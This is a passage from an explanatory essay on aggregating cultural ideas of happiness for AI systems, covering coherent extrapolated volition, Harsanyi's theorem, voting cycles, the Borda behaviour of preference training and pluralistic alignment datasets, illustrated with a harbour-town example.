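Yudkowsky has a good answer, which is that the proposal doesn't require everyone to agree. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely. He also thinks the AI should set a few general rules for the world and not optimise the details of individual lives. If reflection left some people preferring calm and others excitement, the AI would not build a calm town or an exciting one.

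That saves the proposal from an obvious disaster, but it may also leave open which kind of happiness to extend. No one knows how to carry out the extrapolation either, and Yudkowsky himself called parts of the essay obsolete before publishing it. Today's systems can best use the proposal as a check. If a resident would probably regret a change after learning more about it, the system should pause and tell them. If they reject a change, the system should not go ahead on the grounds that a wiser version of them would approve. Yudkowsky gives much the same advice to people who want to help a friend.

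### The part all versions share

A more modest system would extend only what every version of happiness includes. In the harbour town, that means the clinic, safe housing and enough to eat. People who want excitement, calm, satisfaction or good fortune would all be glad of these.

This agreement may not go very deep. As Forethought explains, people with different values agree on goods like health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Suppose two groups each list the improvements they want, in order of priority. The first entries match, but later ones differ, and making one group's next improvement may rule out the other's. A more powerful system would finish the shared improvements sooner, so they would give it less guidance.

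It can also be hard to tell what everyone shares. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn widely shared principles and local customs together as they grow up, and can't reliably distinguish them by introspection. Someone raised among people who prize cheerfulness might believe that everyone wants to be cheerful.

Even a correct list would be dangerous as a complete goal. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. If people have hundreds of values and a system pursues only ten, it will sacrifice the others whenever that helps with the ten.

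The best reply is to treat the shared part as a limit on what the system may do rather than something to maximise. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes such a "floor", consisting of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Nearly every goal requires these means, but they leave open which goals people should have. An honest system couldn't produce lucky surprises by misleading the fishing crew, or raise life satisfaction by hiding news from richer towns. It could still make the town far too quiet if it was open about doing so.

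Polls can also help identify which ideas of happiness people share, which is better than relying on one culture's intuitions. A very powerful system may eventually achieve all the goals people have in common, but most of the world still has plenty of illness and poverty to deal with first.

### Leaving the choice to people

The remaining option is to extend no version and help people pursue whichever they choose. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support flourishing but let its users decide what flourishing means. They distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that experts impose on them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) applies a similar approach to society as a whole. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best possible future looks like, so we should aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain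 open, and people make major decisions after careful thought.

Letting people choose is not entirely neutral. As Yudkowsky puts it, the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Someone has to choose the options, the default for people who don't answer, and whether individuals, families or the whole town should decide. The approach may also appeal to some cultures more than others, since European Americans in the surveys by Ge and colleagues cared more than Chinese respondents about controlling an AI. A person who values fitting in with others, or who sees happiness as something that just happens, may not think that having to keep making choices improves their life.

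People can, however, choose to make fewer decisions themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues would let some users pick an AI that just follows instructions and others pick one that encourages their long-term development. A resident who dislikes making decisions could hand most of them over and take them back later. The best argument for leaving the choice to people is that they can reverse it. Residents who choose too many festivals can cancel some next year, but if a system has spent ten years teaching them to want only quiet, they may never ask for anything else.

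For a system that serves one person at a time, extending that person's own idea of happiness seems the most defensible answer, provided the system also meets a minimum standard of honesty and warns people about choices they are likely to regret. It should ask them how they want to feel, and ask again as they age, move or change jobs. It should not influence their answers in ways they wouldn't accept.

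Letting each resident choose is a less complete answer for things that people share. The harbour has one waterfront, which can't be quiet and host a festival on the same evening. The town still needs some way of combining residents' choices to decide what to build there.

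## Does averaging across cultures give a coherent target?

The simplest way to combine the residents' choices about the waterfront is to average them, and an AI that serves many cultures could do the same with their ideas of happiness. Whether that gives it a coherent target depends on what "coherent" means. It can mean that the target is consistent, so a system can use it to rank any options without contradiction. It can also mean that the people whose ideas were averaged could accept the result. Suppose one half of a couple wants a holiday in Norway and the other wants Sicily. If they average the two locations, they will spend a week in southern Germany. That plan is consistent, but neither of them wanted to go there.

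### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument for adding up what is good for different people is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who set out the idea in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). It uses "utility" for a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its three conditions:

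1. What is better or worse for each person under risk follows expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
2. What is better or worse overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

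Any overall ranking that meets these conditions is equivalent to multiplying each person's utility by a positive weight and adding up the results.

Two prospects that are equally good for everyone must be equally good overall, so overall value depends only on people's utilities. For each person, a coin toss between two plans has a utility halfway between the utilities of the two plans, and its overall value must also be halfway between theirs. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, always behaves this way. The weights are positive because making one person better off and nobody worse off has to count as an improvement.

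The theorem does not determine the weights. If a mixed week is as good for a resident as a coin toss between a calm week and an exciting one, its utility lies halfway between theirs. The three weeks could then score 0, 5 and 10, or 0, 50 and 100. The resident's gambles don't determine which scale to use, or how 10 points for this resident compare with 10 points for a neighbour. Greaves therefore accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the theorem against the charge that it has little to do with ethics, but they also arrive at a weighted sum. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information we have about individuals.

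The conditions are also open to doubt. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second ignores fairness. If two families need the town's only free house equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but expected utility theory counts both options as equally good. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, recommends giving up intuitions about equality where they conflict with the axioms. That may keep the target consistent, but people are more likely to accept losing if they had a fair chance.

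Preferences can also rest on mistaken beliefs. If everyone in town wants a thrilling ride because they overestimate how much they will enjoy it, a system that follows unanimous preferences will build the ride. Greaves avoids this problem by applying the conditions to what is good for people rather than to what they prefer. A welfare-learning system can't avoid it so easily, because it has mostly preferences to learn from.

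### How an average can end at an extreme

Suppose two equally large groups must share one way of dividing their time between excitement and calm. Group A gives excitement a weight of 0.6 and calm a weight of 0.4. Group B gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If x is the share of time spent in excitement, A's score is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which equals 0.4 + 0.2x. B's score is 0.3x + 0.7(1 − x), which equals 0.7 − 0.4x. The sum is 1.1 − 0.2x, which is highest when x is 0 and all the time is spent in calm.

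| Time in excitement | Group A | Group B | Sum | Sum if A's scale is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A system that maximises the sum using the average weights, 0.45 for excitement and 0.55 for calm, gives culture B its favourite outcome and culture A its least favourite, even though the weights look like a compromise.

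Stretching A's scale can reverse the result without changing anyone's wishes. A full switch from calm to excitement raises A's score by 0.2 points and lowers B's by 0.4, so if A's points count more than twice as much as B's, the best choice is all excitement. The rating surveys can't settle which units are right, since their questions don't work in quite the same way in every group. Ipsatized scores, which give everyone's ratings the same spread, don't settle it either, because using them as utilities would mean assuming that nobody cares more intensely than anyone else.

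Much of the trouble comes from the straight-line scores, which treat the tenth exciting evening in a row as being as valuable as the first. If each extra amount of a feeling adds less value, a mixture becomes more attractive. With logarithms, for example, A's score is 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), where x is the share of excitement, so A's ideal is 60 per cent excitement. B's ideal is 30 per cent, and the sum is highest at 45 per cent. Tripling A's scale now moves the answer only to 52.5 per cent. So adding up scores can produce a compromise, provided the system has learned how quickly people tire of each feeling.

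### A midpoint nobody wants

A system could instead ask people how much excitement they would ideally like and try to stay close to their answers. It would then need a rule for how bad it is to miss someone's ideal. Suppose half the population wants to feel excited 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent.

One common rule minimises the sum of the squared misses, which gives large misses extra weight. It gives a target of 50 per cent, which is neither group's ideal. Another rule minimises the sum of the distances. At 50 per cent, each group is 40 points from its ideal, for a total of 80. At 90 per cent, one group has its ideal and the other is 80 points away, so the total is the same. Every target from 10 to 90 per cent has this total, so the second rule doesn't favour any of them. If the group that wants more excitement grows to 51 per cent of the population, the second rule's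 target becomes 90 per cent, while the squared rule's target rises only to 50.8.

The midpoint can be the worst choice in that range. If the first small departure from an ideal does the most harm, the penalty might grow with the square root of the distance from that ideal. The two groups' penalties then add up to 1.26 at the midpoint but 0.89 at either group's ideal.

The right rule depends on what people are sharing. Someone who wants ten quiet evenings and gets five may feel half satisfied. But turning the music down halfway at a concert does little for someone trying to sleep nearby, and the audience can no longer hear it properly.

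### Majorities that go round in circles

A system could avoid these scales altogether by asking people only to rank the options and letting majorities decide. Suppose there are three equally large groups:

- Group 1 ranks calm first, then excitement, then good fortune.
- Group 2 ranks excitement first, then good fortune, then calm.
- Group 3 ranks good fortune first, then calm, then excitement.

Two groups out of three prefer calm to excitement, two prefer excitement to good fortune, and two prefer good fortune to calm. A system that always followed the majority would move the town from excitement to calm, from calm to good fortune, and from good fortune back to excitement. This pattern, in which each group's preferences are consistent but the majority's are not, is called a Condorcet cycle. A weighted sum avoids the cycle by giving each option a single number, but it requires a measure of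 how strongly people feel.

If three people rank three options at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is only 1 in 18. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under a fairly general model of random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. They also proved that a single score can represent majority preferences only if there are no cycles. These results matter for language models because a model can give an enormous number of answers to the same question.

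People's ideas of happiness are less random than that. If the only question is how much excitement to have, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority votes can't form a cycle, because the ideal of the person in the middle beats or ties with every alternative. Good fortune adds a second dimension, which makes cycles possible. The surveys of ideal affect don't ask people to rank good fortune against calm and excitement, so they can't show how likely a cycle is.

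### Counting people or counting countries

Even on a common scale, the average depends on how much each group counts. Suppose group A is 10 million people in one country and group B is 4 million people spread across three countries, and each person has the same straight-line scores as before. Switching from calm to excitement raises the score of each person in A by 0.2 and lowers the score of each person in B by 0.4. If every person counts equally, A gains 10 million × 0.2 = 2 million points and B loses 4 million × 0.4 = 1.6 million, so excitement scores higher. If every country counts equally, A's one country gains 0.2 and B's three countries lose 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so calm scores higher.

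Averaging over people treats individuals as equals, but a few very large countries could outvote many small cultures. Averaging over countries protects small cultures but makes the answer depend on borders. If a country that prefers excitement split into seven, excitement could win even though nobody had changed their mind. For a system meant to promote the welfare of individuals, counting people seems the better starting point. Limits on what a majority may impose can protect minorities.

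Researchers often use neither method and average the answers of whoever took part. In the 63-country study by Gardiner and colleagues, the United States is 1.6 per cent of the countries but supplied 8.9 per cent of the participants. Switzerland had 755 participants, more than China (432) and India (221) combined. An average of all the participants would therefore weight countries neither equally nor by population.

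How regions are weighted sometimes makes little difference to the average. Crabtree and Lai report that 72 per cent of people worldwide prefer a calm life and 16 per cent prefer an exciting one. Counting each of their 11 regions equally changes those figures to 72.5 and 18.8 per cent.

A developer who checks only a model's prediction for the whole population can also miss large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equal groups in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population.

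The weights also affect real models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of the participants in PRISM, a widely used collection of people's ratings of AI answers, come from the United States and Britain. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 of PRISM's raters to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They then tested models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative group of Americans. Models trained on this panel's ratings did best, and models trained on everyone's unweighted ratings did worse than models trained on reweighted ones.

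That is good evidence that changing who counts can change what a model learns. But some members of the "American" panel lived in other countries. Matching people on age and religion may not be enough if their cultures differ in other ways.

### The price of good fortune

Adding good fortune to an average of feelings requires deciding how many points of feeling a point of good fortune is worth. In the harbour town, the festival plan scored 8 for pleasant, 9 for lively and 3 for fortunate, while the mixed plan scored 8, 5 and 8. If a resident cares about all three and counts a point of good fortune as r points of feeling, the festival plan is worth 17 + 3r and the mixed plan 13 + 8r. The mixed plan is better only if r is more than 0.8.

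The surveys of ideal affect don't reveal r, because they cover only feelings. Gallup's poll doesn't either, because it had no question about how much calm people would give up for a safer house or a healthier child. Researchers can estimate how much life satisfaction rises with income, but that treats money as a means to satisfaction. People for whom good fortune is part of happiness might value their children's health for more than the satisfaction it brings them.

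Researchers could ask people about such trades directly in surveys. The answers would probably depend on how much people had, since a family without savings has more reason to give up a festival in exchange for savings. A single worldwide value of r would therefore be a mistake even if everyone had the same idea of happiness.

### What preference training does with disagreement

Developers of language models already combine people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the developer trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each comparison, so it has to give each answer a single score even when people disagree.

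In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, how often people prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

Suppose three residents rank excitement first, calm second and good fortune third. Two others rank calm first, good fortune second and excitement third. The table shows how often each option wins.

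| Option | Against excitement | Against calm | Against good fortune | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Calm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Good fortune | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Calm has the highest Borda count, although a majority prefers excitement to each of the other options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. Without good fortune as an option, excitement would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on which alternatives people see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that adding these near-copies can change the other answers' scores.

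People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three residents who like excitement pretended to like calm least, excitement would win.

In this example calm, the Borda winner, is arguably the more acceptable choice, because no resident ranks it last and two rank excitement last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics complain that it therefore rewards bland answers. For example, an AI trained this way might recommend a pleasant walk to everyone because few people would object.

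A more serious problem is that comparisons don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students may lose the information they need to afford college. Similarly, an AI trained mostly on feedback from people who find quiet slightly dull could learn to neglect the few who badly need it.

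Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training does rank answers by average utility if people's differences behave like random noise that is the same for every answer. Cultural disagreement is unlikely to behave that way, because people may agree about one answer and be sharply divided over another.

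Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can lose in the worst case. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people pick the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.2 more to them. If each person makes only one comparison, their formula implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average. Standard training has a weaker guarantee, and with some ways of choosing the pairs it has none. Typical losses could be much smaller.

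A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a model to do as well as it can in direct comparisons with any rival. Given the cycle of calm, excitement and good fortune, the model would choose each a third of the time. That may be fine for a chatbot that suggests weekend plans, but it doesn't work for decisions that can't be split, such as whether a town should build a sea wall.

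Asking each person for slightly more information would also help. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with an option worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average value and each wins half the comparisons, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish the two options, but two are enough under some further assumptions.

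### Preferences from many countries

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement in what a model learns. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims. A model asked what makes a happy life could describe the range of views people hold, answer faithfully from a particular point of view, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. A model that followed the third aim and matched the Gallup figures would recommend a calm life about 72 per cent of the time.

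These aims suit a model that gives advice better than one that acts. An advising model can describe both a calm waterfront and a lively one, but a system that manages the waterfront has to choose between them. In Wu and Bodhwani's review, no study that met the criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

New datasets at least make the disagreement easier to see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional and secular ones. People disagreed widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

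The usual way of collecting preferences makes this hard to correct, because people choose among answers that a model has written. If all four answers recommend a night out, nobody can express a preference for a night in. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets containing at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons in the same five countries.

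Agarwal and colleagues started from survey answers instead. They had language models turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained separate models for five of the countries, which reduced the average error in matching each country's values by up to 27.7 per cent. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new models' replies more typical of their country. But the researchers didn't ask which reply people would want for themselves, so a model could do well by giving everyone in Japan the average Japanese answer.

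Neither dataset measures ideal affect, and even one that did would have to account for people using the same word to mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant that the AI should cite its sources, others that it should follow experts, and others that it should offer unpopular views. If people mean such different things by a word as plain as "truthfulness", an average of their requests for "happiness" could also combine requests for different things.

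### Why averaging may work well enough

The worked examples make averaging look worse than it may be in practice, because they use groups that want very different things. The measured gaps are much smaller. If a population contained equal numbers of European Americans and East Asians, a d of 0.32 would mean that the gap between the two groups accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in how much people want excitement. Even the gap between South Koreans and Japanese would account for only about 15 per cent. (The formula is d² / (d² + 4).)

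European Americans, East Asian Americans and East Asians all rate calm above excitement, and most people in nearly every country prefer a calm life, so an average across cultures would not combine opposite ideals. Most of the disagreement is between individuals within the same culture, and national averages already combine those differences.

Small differences can add up, though. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a person came from, based on their answers to the whole values survey. It was right 89 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing. Cultures may therefore differ more in their overall idea of a good life than in how much excitement they want.

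If most disagreement is between individuals, a system should adapt to individuals instead of countries. When one person wants 90 per cent excitement and another wants 10, a system that plans their evenings separately can satisfy both without a common scale, weights or a vote. Many participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study took a similar view, distinguishing what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. An average could serve as the default, and the choice of default matters much less if people can easily change it.

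Tailoring needs limits even in private life. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust an AI as long as it still respects the community's rules. Someone who finds street racing exciting shouldn't get an AI that helps arrange it. Setting those bounds is a collective decision, and the usual pairwise comparisons can't separate what people want for themselves from what they think is good for everyone.

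### Shared places and permanent choices

Tailoring fails when people have to share the result, as with the waterfront, a school timetable or a rule about noise after eleven. Even if each household has an AI tailored well to its wishes, an evening that one household finds exciting can keep another awake.

Tailoring can also destroy things that people enjoy only together. Suppose 1,000 residents mildly prefer a quiet evening but would gladly join a festival if their neighbours went. If each has an AI that plans the evening they would choose on their own, everyone stays at home and the festival closes without anyone deciding to end it. Averaging what the residents wanted for their own evenings would not have saved it.

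For many shared things, taking turns or dividing the space is better than blending. The waterfront could host festivals on some evenings and stay quiet on others, or the town could put the stage at one end and the benches at the other. People would then get what they want on some evenings or in part of the space, instead of a half-loud compromise. The town still needs weights to decide how many evenings each side gets, but with a modest mistake in the weights, someone would lose only a few evenings.

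Permanent choices are harder because the town can't correct a mistake. Concreting over a quiet beach to build a concert arena would affect people who aren't born yet and so can't be asked. Raising a generation of children with AI tutors that praise only excitement could be just as hard to undo.

When a permanent choice can't wait, the system can at least avoid relying on one set of weights. Suppose the town must fix its division of time for a century and can't tell whether group A's scale should count once or three times. Choosing all calm falls 0.2 points short of the best sum if A's scale should count three times, and choosing all excitement falls 0.2 short if it should count once. An even split falls only 0.1 short in either case. If the choice can wait, as it often can, the town could hire a floating stage for a few summers, ask residents what they thought of it, and leave the beach as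 it is until they answer.
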